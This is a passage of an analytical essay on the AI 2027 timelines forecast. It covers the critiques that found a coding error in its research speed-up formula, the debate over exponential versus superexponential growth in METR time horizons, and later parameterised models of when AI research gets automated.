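Here m₀ is the factor today, m₁ is the factor when the superhuman coder arrives, and s is the share of the way covered so far. Nothing in the formula makes April 2025 special, so titotal gave s negative values to see what the formula implied about the past. For 2022 it gave a factor of about 0.6, which would mean that research was slower with AI than without it. It also implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. In the same write-up, Jurkovic had estimated that the AI tools of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

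titotal concluded that the formula was unjustified. The forecasters looked into it and found a coding error. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the part of the factor above 1 and then add the 1 back:

factor = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) ÷ (m₀ − 1))ˢ

With Lifland's values of 1.1 and 8.5, the two formulas compare as follows:

| Share of the way to a superhuman coder | As coded | As intended |
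|---|---|---|
| −50% (in the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0% (April 2025) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The formulas agree at 0% and 100%, the only points for which the forecasters had supplied numbers, so checking the inputs would not have exposed the mistake. Between those points, the coded version speeds research up too early. Correcting the error moves Lifland's Method 1 median about nine months later. The forecasters admitted that they had not run a backcast before publishing and would have caught the error if they had.

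The write-up contained almost no equations, so nobody outside the team could have spotted the error by comparing it with the code. The forecasters conceded that their description was too vague to prove what Lifland had intended. Their best evidence was that the code stored these factors with the 1 already subtracted, which would have been an odd choice if he had intended something else.

After they fixed the formula, its past values roughly matched an average of six people's estimates of how much AI had helped research over the years. This is only mildly reassuring, because the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project. The match shows only that the formula now fits the group's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

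The error mattered because the result depends heavily on this part of the model. titotal notes that without the research speed-up, Lifland's median in Method 2 would have been four years later. Peter Johnson, who had examined the code before titotal did, argued that the speed-up and the accelerating growth curve together determined the headline result, while inputs such as the starting horizon and the threshold hardly mattered. He thought the forecasters should have said so prominently.

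Johnson also suspected them of counting the same evidence twice. They cited the recent acceleration in METR's data as a reason to expect accelerating growth, but AI speeding up research could explain that acceleration by itself. Lifland replied that longer tasks might get easier to master even if AI contributed nothing to research, so the two mechanisms were distinct. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer Johnson, because one short run of data can't show how much each mechanism contributed.

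The same design also caused a smaller confusion. The model applied the speed-up to every run, so even the runs labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially in calendar time. The forecasters later amended the label.

### The starting horizon and the unused curve

Every run of Method 1 began with a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR reports wide error bars for its measurements. titotal was right that this understates the uncertainty, but the starting value makes little difference to the forecast date. If the true figure were half as large, the model would need one more doubling, which adds four and a half months before the research speed-up and less after it. The forecasters replied to titotal with much the same argument.

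When a Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The most likely date stayed the same because the accelerating curve reaches infinity on a fixed date wherever it starts.

RE-Bench mattered even less than the starting horizon. titotal read the code for Method 2 and found nothing that used the fitted curve. The simulation instead took its saturation date from a range that each forecaster entered. The curve gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland entered September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the curve had "informed" these judgements.

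The curve also depended on a guess about the highest score AI could reach. Benchmark scores tend to level off, but the ceiling can't be determined from data collected before they do. When titotal used an algorithm to fit the ceiling, the result was barely above the scores AI had already reached. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. They were right to reject the lower one, since METR's own reference solutions score 1.0, well above the best AI at the time. But they also wrote that changing the ceiling hardly affected the forecast, after trying only values from about 1.75 to 2.25. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the saturation score of 1.5.

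titotal had to correct part of this criticism. The original post accused the forecasters of leaving their saturation estimates out of the write-up and called this a falsehood. In fact the estimates were in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal apologised and withdrew the word, but maintained that most readers would assume the curve fed into the simulation. The forecasters agreed that they had not been clear and added a sentence to say that the curve only informed their estimates. They also agreed that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose. It was left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper, and they had been short of time. They dropped it from the successor model.

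In a smaller later edit, titotal acknowledges that a run using only median values approximates the full simulation, since the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. The forecasters checked and found that this hardly affected the date. In another small edit, titotal retracts a claim that any AI able to do a thousand-year task would be superintelligent, because some existing software already took a thousand person-years of work.

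The forecasters also withdrew their suggestion that the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it was a reason to expect accelerating growth. titotal pointed out that it works the other way, because it makes progress look faster than it was. If companies used to hold models back for seven months and now wait only one, the models' release dates are closer together than their completion dates.

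### The graph that did not come from the model

The scenario's note on why the team forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027 included a graph of METR's data with an upward curve through it. Scott Alexander shared a version of the graph as "AI 2027's prediction". Kokotajlo posted that a new data point was consistent with the prediction, but warned that it was far too early to tell.

titotal found that the curve did not match the model. The caption described each doubling as 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out the two earliest AIs in METR's data, which fitted the curve badly. Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced the curve, which he had meant as a rough illustration. He then plotted actual runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and agreed that the public graph did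 not represent them.

Months later the team discovered an error in the code that drew the curve. It had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the time horizon instead of doublings of the horizon itself. They apologised but thought titotal had exaggerated the error's importance. They pointed out that the public curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model did. If they had used a typical run, the new data would have looked like stronger support for an early date.

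They are probably right about the direction. But the data didn't test the model, because they matched a curve that no version of the model had generated. The team also accepted that the new points were stronger evidence of how fast horizons were doubling than of whether the doubling was accelerating, which was the controversial part of the prediction.

### What the corrections changed

The largest corrections came from Peter Johnson, whose criticism attracted far less attention than titotal's. In his AXRP interview, Lifland said Johnson had found problems first but "didn't write a big post about it". Lifland credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change in an update dated May 2025. The update moved the Method 1 median from August 2027 to February 2029 and the Method 2 median from December 2028 to March 2030.

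Most of that shift came from a more realistic treatment of diminishing returns. The new version assumed that each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress, so discoveries take more effort as they accumulate. This change added 13 months to Method 1 and eight to Method 2. Letting accelerating growth begin at a later, uncertain point added another five months to Method 1. The remaining changes had smaller effects, some in the opposite direction.

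The forecasters reported in their full reply of December 2025 that the fixes together had moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in Method 1 by 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of one by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to about 30%. About nine of the 27 months were directly due to titotal's criticism of the research speed-up. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each under a bounty scheme for critics.

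The forecasters at first said that titotal's criticisms would not significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later crossed that out. They continued to reject most of the critique, especially its title, because a 30% chance by the end of 2027 is still a serious possibility. The model held up as an illustration of how an early date could come about, but did much worse as an estimate of the date. The median moved by more than two years, mostly because two outsiders had read the code rather than because of any news about AI.

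These figures don't include some other mistakes. In December Lifland noted that he had reasoned incorrectly about cost and speed in Method 2. A superhuman coder has to work fast and be available in many copies, but he had reasoned about price instead of the number of copies. He wrote that the correct calculation would have given about eight months from one set of data and 22 months from another, compared with his published estimate of seven.

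Even so, the errors were smaller than the disagreements between forecasters. FutureSearch's median for Method 2 was about four years later than Lifland's before any corrections. Ordinary changes of mind can also be larger than the nine-month bug. FutureSearch reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland each brought their forecasts forward by about a year and a half, citing faster growth in time horizons and better coding agents. The corrections would have mattered much more to someone who had relied on 2027 in particular than to someone who had treated the original output as one informed opinion among several.

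The backcast did show that the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated needed rethinking. The AI Futures Project assumed smaller speed-ups in its successor model, which is a significant reason that model's dates are later.

### Review after publication

The economist Tyler Cowen linked to titotal's post as vindication of his view that warnings about AI doom need formal modelling and traditional peer review. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the exchange was already peer review: "This is the peer! This is the review!" The forecasters had published their reasoning and code, a capable outsider had criticised them in detail, and the forecasters had fixed the errors.

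Mowshowitz accepted that the backcast was technically correct, that the release-delay argument pointed the wrong way, that the parameters needed more uncertainty, and that the gaps in Method 2 were mostly guesses. But he thought a forecaster should have to justify a modelling choice only if it affects the result, and he doubted that every mismatch with the past did. An AI agent might be almost useless until it crosses some threshold and then improve research quickly. If so, we could infer little about the next few years from a small speed-up so far. That is a reasonable point about AI, but in this instance the mismatch did affect the result, by nine months, and the only way to find that out was to track down its cause.

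A reader replied to Mowshowitz that peer review comes before publication for a good reason, since most people who will ever read AI 2027 read the uncorrected version. titotal's account supports this. titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, and looked at the code only after the scenario had spread widely, including through a video with millions of views. If critics choose their targets that way, a forecast gets its closest scrutiny after it has reached its audience. The May update did not appear on the website until June, and it was not announced. By then titotal had written most of the critique, which was about the old version.

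Review before publication did not catch the error either. According to the team, hundreds of people commented on drafts of the scenario, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. But commenting on the scenario did not require running the simulation, and a journal's referees might also have read the text without running the code. The correction was possible because the code was open, since the write-up was too vague for anyone to rebuild the model from it. It would have been better still if the forecasters had paid someone to run the model backwards in March 2025, a test that needed no new data and that titotal later did in spare time.

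### Caveats and the name

titotal also objected to how the team had presented the work. The website offered five appendices of "detailed research supporting these predictions", along with code and sophisticated-looking charts. A casual reader, titotal thought, would take the dates for well-founded extrapolations from data.

The forecasters replied that they had never claimed this. On the front page, they had called the scenario a best guess and described predicting superhuman AI as an impossible task, like predicting a third world war. The main chart of the timelines forecast showed three distributions, one with a median in the 2030s, so readers should have seen that the answer depended on judgement. The forecasters thought anyone familiar with AI forecasting would expect guesswork.

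Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The difference between them, as one commenter on titotal's post pointed out, is that extensive research had informed the forecast, but the forecast did not follow from that research. Members of the team blurred this difference when they cited the length of the appendices as a reason to take the scenario seriously. Another commenter suggested reading the model as a check that the team's views did not contradict known trends. Lifland later described the model's role in similar terms, and saying this at the top of the page would have prevented much of the dispute.

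Lifland explained that he may have omitted such a sentence because he assumed everyone knew these forecasts relied on intuition. After the critique he was still reluctant to add a warning, because he feared that people outside his intellectual community would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative. He acknowledged that this might be motivated reasoning, and that he had been frustrated when other forecasters left out the same warning. His worry has some basis, but hiding a weakness from readers who might overreact to it leaves other readers too confident in the forecast, and makes the weakness much more damaging when a critic finds it.

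A warning might not have achieved much, either. In a later discussion, one commenter complained that forecasters always list a dozen caveats, and that readers always ignore them and then accuse the forecasters of claiming rigour. For example, according to AXRP's interview, the team launched the successor model with a front page showing results from Lifland's parameters, labelled as his. Journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo anyway, so the team showed Kokotajlo's numbers instead.

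Someone replied to the commenter who had complained about readers that the uncertainty would have been harder to ignore with a title like "AI 2027–2047". Lifland told AXRP that the name had made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He thought this was good on the whole, because many people had moved towards the view that advanced AI could arrive soon, though some had fixed on 2027 exactly. The website had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, before the disclaimer about intuitive judgement was added in December 2025.

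## Choosing the curve: why the same data give different dates

Lifland gave 45% weight each to steady doubling and to doubling that speeds up. From the same starting point, the two rules reach his ten-year threshold three years apart. Much of the argument over AI 2027's model was about whether he had good reason to use the faster rule.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Growth is superexponential if its doubling time shrinks. Infinitely many curves fit that description, and AI 2027 used one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4, and the third just over 3.5. titotal worked out the equation for this curve.

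Call the starting horizon H₀, the first doubling time T₀ and the reduction a. The doubling times form a geometric series, so the first n doublings take:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) ÷ a

After n doublings the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ. Solving the first equation for n and substituting gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative (about −6.6 when a is 0.1), so the horizon grows as the bracket shrinks. When t equals T₀ ÷ a, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. With AI 2027's values, this happens after 45 months, in early 2029, whatever the starting horizon. The formula is meaningless after that date, and when titotal tried 2030, it gave a complex number.

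These are the waits in months from a 15-minute horizon, leaving out the research speed-up and the other adjustments in Method 1:

| Horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One work-week (40 hours) | 33 | 24 |
| One work-month (167 hours) | 42 | 28 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 58 | 34 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 work-years | 103 | 41 |

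On the accelerating curve, the horizon climbs from a month to 1,000 years in only 13 months, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The date depends a great deal on how much faster each doubling is than the last. The horizon reaches ten work-years after 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, but after 22 months if each takes 20% less. The original model used exactly 10% in every accelerating run. Lifland later told AXRP that the team had picked that number because it seemed roughly reasonable, and his May 2025 update used a range instead.

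The formula also explains why the Reddit user's test with a 15-nanosecond start moved the median forecast but not the most likely date. The shorter start adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. On the accelerating curve, they lengthen the wait for a ten-year horizon only from 37 months to just under 45.

In the December 2025 reply to titotal, Lifland and his colleagues argued that the test should have changed two inputs, not one. In their view, the doubling time depends on the level of capability rather than the date, so a modeller who starts from a shorter horizon should also start from a longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. By that rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling. This is a fair answer to the test, but the forecast still depends heavily on the current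 doubling time. The forecasters' own 80% interval for the current doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which means the horizon would become infinite anywhere from 25 to 90 months from the start.

### Eleven points and six futures

To show how little the data constrained the choice, titotal fitted two curves to the same 11 measurements from METR. One was the formula above, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also has three adjustable numbers:

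H(t) = H₀ × 2^(Bt + At²)

Here t is in years, H₀ is again 9.5 minutes, B is 2.17 and A is 0.1. The doubling time starts at about five and a half months and falls below four months after five years, but it never reaches zero. The two curves fit the data almost equally well. By 2030 the first curve has reached infinity, while quadexp is at a horizon of a few months.

Evidence that doubling times are falling is therefore not evidence for AI 2027's particular curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that improves itself. If some measure of intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be superexponential, but it would not necessarily reach infinity by a finite date. The paper argues that in a realistic model, this milder acceleration is much more likely than growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

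Quadexp was also one of the six curves that titotal drew without endorsing any of them. They reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder on these dates:

| Assumption | Month and a half (Jurkovic) | Ten years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, ignoring the earliest AIs | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's values and the research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
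| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The AI 2027 team liked this exercise and said it would have fit on their own blog. The horizon reported in November 2026 has since ruled out the two steepest curves. It was about a working week, and that was at 50% success, an easier standard than the 80% these thresholds require.

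More data did not make the choice much easier. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted four curves to the results from METR's enlarged task suite, and all four fitted about equally well. Steady doubling gave a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. A quadratic curve gave November 2027 and December 2029 for the same horizons, and a power law gave dates in between. A curve that levels off almost never reached either horizon. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date stayed where Moss's prior assumptions had put it, so the data contained essentially no information about it.

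A METR researcher replied that the full record since 2019 would probably favour steady doubling or a slight acceleration. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit, although the trend now had a visible kink in 2024. A kink makes it hard to choose a curve because, with only a few points on either side, a single switch to a faster steady rate looks much like continuous acceleration.

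### Why a ceiling stays hidden

Many technologies follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off. The usual formula is the logistic:

H(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth, and m is the midpoint, where the curve bends and H is half of K. Far below the ceiling, the curve is nearly indistinguishable from an exponential. It falls short by a fraction equal to H ÷ K, so an AI with a 40-hour horizon and a 1,000-hour ceiling would be only 4% below the exponential path. With a million-hour ceiling the shortfall would be far smaller, but nobody could tell the two ceilings apart, because the error bars on METR's horizons have typically been a factor of two in each direction. The shortfall reaches a factor of two only at the midpoint. Until about then, a modeller can double the ceiling, move the midpoint one doubling time later,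 and fit the data about as well as before.

A program that fits an S-curve will return a ceiling anyway. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons up to November 2025 and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR's own S-curve fit had put the inflection point far in the future. One likely reason is that Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR's trend line minimises errors in its logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on a model with a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, which is more than GPT-4o's entire horizon, so the last few models largely determine the fit.

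The best models had horizons of about two hours in mid-2025, so a bend at that point implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. By spring 2026 a model had reached 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues also built a model in which AI's overall ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In this model, ability can keep growing rapidly as long as a new S-curve takes off when the previous one flattens. Their fit put the bend for language models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The projections stayed close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then levelled off, but the horizons reported in November show no such plateau. Ge and colleagues had offered the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim it was a rigorous forecast. They may still be right that steady growth consists of successive breakthroughs. If so, its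 continuation depends on the next breakthrough, and past horizons contain no information about whether that will come.

### The case for acceleration

titotal complained that AI 2027 gave hardly any reasons for its accelerating curve. In December 2025 Lifland agreed that his thinking had been underdeveloped, but he had concluded that 45% was too low. By August 2026 he put about 90% on superexponential growth.

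Lifland's main argument starts from the definition of a time horizon. An AI has a finite 80% horizon only if its success rate drops below 80% at some task length. Suppose an AI eventually surpasses the best human programmers at tasks of every length. The scale includes only tasks that people can do, so if the AI does those reliably at any length, its horizon is infinite, even if it can't solve problems of unlimited difficulty. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must accelerate at some point before such an AI exists. He thinks the acceleration would probably be gradual and begin well before that point. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, called this a good argument but added that there is little data on how strong the acceleration will be.

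Lifland also argues that doubling the time horizon depends on different skills for short and long tasks. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly means learning many separate pieces of specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly mean getting better at planning, breaking a job into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills help with nearly every long task, and repeatedly within each one, so a modest improvement in them might be enough to double a long horizon.

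Neither argument depends on AI speeding up research. Lifland expects each doubling of the horizon to need a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the last. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If companies' spending slowed, horizons could still grow at a steady rate over time, even though each doubling needed a smaller increase in effective compute.

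### Where the arguments are weak

titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier in this way even for people. An amateur might manage a week-long job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. The problem should be worse for language models, which learn from examples, since there are many more examples of short tasks.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* compares testing AIs with hiring people. An employer can use a week-long trial to choose someone for a job that will last years, because people who do well in the trial tend to do well in the job. AIs can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. This is a serious objection to the argument from shared skills, which assumes that ability on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones much as it does in people. The essay still treats acceleration within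 five years as plausible, because an AI that could do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it. But METR's week-long tasks resemble work trials more than real weeks of work, so the acceleration might not begin until the measured horizon is several months.

The same essay objects that the argument from infinite horizons assumes superintelligence will arrive, so it can't be a reason to expect superintelligence sooner. If steady doubling can't produce superintelligence, then either growth will accelerate or the current path doesn't lead to superintelligence. The author leans towards the second conclusion.

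It also requires the horizon to be infinite, not just enormous. Lifland replied that steady doubling might not reach even an enormous horizon by the time other methods predict superintelligence. That depends on the doubling time. At the 3.6 months reported in November 2026, a 40-hour horizon would grow to a million work-years by about 2034 without further acceleration.

titotal thought infinite horizons were unreasonable because a person with unlimited time could accomplish so much. Lifland's definition largely avoids this objection, since his AI only has to be reliable at whatever people can do. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* raises a harder problem. Suppose an AI makes a fatal, unnoticed mistake on one step in a thousand. It will complete a 223-step task 80% of the time, but a task ten times as long only 11% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon,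 so steady gains in reliability produce steady doubling, and the horizon becomes infinite only if the error rate is exactly zero. If AIs fail at long tasks because they lack the skill to see the solution, enough skill could remove the limit altogether. METR's longer tasks have more steps and are also harder, so its results don't show which kind of failure matters more.

Lifland gives a partial answer in his reply, using a thought experiment about programmers who work 100 times faster than normal. If an ordinary programmer has a 2% chance of completing some very long task, a sped-up programmer could make 100 independent attempts in the same time and have an 87% chance of at least one success. This helps only if the programmer can tell which attempt succeeded, so random errors would limit an AI's horizon much more on work that has no reliable test.

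Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, found another gap in Lifland's argument, which is that METR's task lengths ignore failed human attempts. If only one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, and an AI can do it 30% of the time, the AI is far better than people at that task, yet its 50% horizon may be under an hour. An AI could therefore outperform humans at every length without having an infinite horizon. Lifland said he preferred a definition that assumes the person will always finish eventually. This strengthens his argument, but the argument is then not quite about the quantity METR measures.

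### What measurements could settle

Lifland told AXRP that his belief in eventual acceleration is "not really sensitive to the past data". He chose the size of the reduction for his later model by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, without knowing what his answers implied for the forecast, and then looking for a value that roughly matched them. He also gave some weight to fitting the past data. His median for the reduction was 8%. His estimates suggested that substantial acceleration would begin only at horizons of weeks to months, and that the formula accelerates too much before then. If so, steady growth up to a working week doesn't count against his view, and the faster growth since 2024 gives it little support.

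The data so far don't show which of the main candidate curves is right. The measured horizon rose about 40-fold over 20 months. For the same period, AI 2027's accelerating curve, without the research speed-up, gives a 48-fold rise, and steady doubling every 3.8 months gives a 38-fold rise. By August 2027 the accelerating curve would put the horizon at about eight months of work, while steady doubling would put it at about six weeks. By February 2028 the two would differ by a factor of more than 50, and METR could easily tell them apart if it had enough tasks of those lengths.

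Telling whether growth is accelerating also requires accurate human times for long tasks. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR consistently overestimates how long people need for the long tasks nobody has timed, growth will seem to accelerate when it hasn't. Underestimates could hide a real acceleration. Plotting horizons against calendar dates adds another problem, because the recent speed-up may simply reflect extra spending on reinforcement learning, as *METR Time Horizons* suggests. Testing Lifland's claim directly would require plotting horizons against effective compute, which outsiders can only estimate.

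A better test may be how quickly an AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If planning skills are making long tasks relatively easier, the fall should be more gradual in newer AIs. Lifland predicts this but acknowledges that it doesn't seem to be happening yet. Nguyen and Fithian found that a statistical model with the same rate of decline for all 26 AIs predicted better than one with a separate rate for each on 11 of 12 measures. This is consistent with a rate that has hardly changed, but it could also be because separate rates are harder to estimate from so few tasks.

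In Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, difficulty rises steadily with task length from 30 minutes up to METR's longest tasks, so there is no sign yet that doublings of the time horizon are getting easier. The two statisticians see no reason to assume that this pattern will continue. If difficulty barely rose over some range of longer tasks, horizons would grow faster for a while, and if it rose steeply, they would grow more slowly. Researchers could look for either change once they had tasks lasting weeks.

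For tasks longer than a few months, forecasters have to rely on arguments alone, since nobody is going to time a large group of people on ten-year tasks. It also becomes unclear what a time horizon means. Kwa points out that people usually do months-long work together, while METR's tasks are self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give, and METR has no tasks that would show which. The AI Futures Project's later model still has to assume a rate of acceleration over this range, and Kwa says this one assumption can move its date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

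## Three, eight and thirty-three parameters: does more detail help?

A trend line through time horizons doesn't account for AI starting to help with the research that improves it. Three models from between December 2025 and August 2026 try to forecast when AI will take over that research. The largest has 33 parameters and represents most of the process, while the smallest has three and amounts to one line of arithmetic. The people who built them know each other and borrow each other's estimates, so comparing the models shows fairly clearly what the extra detail does.

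### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), measures AI capability in effective compute. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of a company's coding tasks. The model combines human and AI work across these tasks, assuming that extra labour on one does little to make up for a shortage on another. It also assumes diminishing returns to labour, so doubling labour makes coding only about 1.4 times faster.

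Coding speed and available computing power determine how many experiments the company can run. The model multiplies that number by "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The product determines how fast algorithms improve, and better algorithms raise effective compute, completing the feedback loop.

The forecast has two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the research taste of the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers. The time between the two milestones depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves. After the second milestone, AIs improve themselves, although in some runs this stalls and progress has to wait for more computing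 power.

The model uses METR's time horizons at only one point. It relates them to effective compute and extends the relationship until the horizon reaches the level an automated coder would need. Lifland put that level at about 125 years of human work. Kokotajlo put it at three years, then lowered it to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

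The project says that data supports only some of the parameter values and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". Some of these guesses have very wide ranges. For example, the 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

The forecast date for the automated coder depends most on one parameter, the assumed acceleration in time horizons. Thomas Kwa says it can move the date from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings the model gave 2029, and when he switched to steady doubling and changed nothing else, it gave 2034. When he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, it gave 2030. A reader who switched to steady doubling on the project's website got 2042. METR's data can't yet show whether growth in time horizons is accelerating, and the other 32 parameters don't remove that uncertainty.

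The extra parts do change the forecast, though. With median values, the accelerating version of the AI 2027 model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The project breaks down the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| The company's computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
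| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| Revised parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

The older model also made hidden assumptions about these things. Because it left out experiments, it implicitly assumed that a lack of computing power for them could never slow research. The forecasters say they hadn't realised it also assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, algorithms would improve twice as fast for ever.

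### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to support a forecast this sensitive to it. In about 15 hours he built a smaller model without it, which he published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations:

S′(t) = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E₅₀))

S′ is the rate at which S grows, t is time, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses to estimate time horizons. The logarithms are natural ones. The other symbols are:

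| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of algorithms | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of AI research tasks that AI can do | 25% to 50% in January 2026 |
| E₅₀ | Effective compute (C × S) at which f is 50% | Follows from the starting value of f |
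| v | How quickly automation rises with effective compute | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |
| α | Returns to labour | 12% to 35% of α + ζ |
| ζ | Returns to computing power | α + ζ between 0.8 and 1 |
| β | How quickly further improvements get harder to find | 0.3 to 1 |

The term L ÷ (1 − f) represents people moving to the tasks AI can't do. When AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and when AI does 99%, each gets 100 times as much. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Kwa chose it because it is conservative. In his model f approaches 100% but never reaches it, and no amount of AI labour on the automated tasks makes up for a shortage of people on the others.

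The exponent α then greatly reduces the benefit. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research only about 2.6 times as productive. The exponent β makes progress harder as S grows, so if research effort stayed constant, each doubling of S would cut its growth rate by 19% at the low end of β's range and by half at the high end.

A rough version of the forecast needs only the second equation. For f to rise from 50% to 99%, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), because the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6. With efficiency growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If 1/v is 1.5, effective compute must grow about a thousandfold, which takes 2.7 years. If 1/v is 4.2, it must grow about 240 million-fold, which takes 7.5 years.

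Starting in January 2026 from the middle of Kwa's ranges, with f at 37.5% and 1/v at 2.85, this arithmetic reaches 99% in about September 2031. The median in his full simulation is in the second half of 2032. The rough version ignores the boost from automation, the growing difficulty of research and the later slowdown in the growth of computing power, but these seem to nearly cancel out.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v moved the date most. The split between labour and computing power hardly mattered, because both were growing fast. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless somebody deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall. By a wall he means something like growth in computing power and staff slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing new worth spending money on.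 A sceptic expects roughly that, so the exception is a large one. A member of the AI Futures Project told him that the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was more uncertain.

He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but wrote that "a backtest is likely not feasible". AI automated very little research before 2025, so the earlier data contain little of the main effect he was modeling. In the discussion afterwards, he suggested a weaker check. It assumes that AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025, and that a year later it was as useful as having 1.6 times as many engineers, which in his model means it could do 37.5% of tasks. With 13-fold growth in effective compute, that rise implies a 1/v of at most 2.9, near the middle of his range.

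The 1.6 came from the AI Futures Project's website, where the project had forgotten to update it to 1.8. With 1.8, the implied 1/v falls to 2.2, and the wait between 50% and 99% automation falls from just over five years to about four. Both values are guesses, and since changing one to the other moves the forecast by more than a year, better data on how much AI helps would be more useful than another equation.

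### Three parameters

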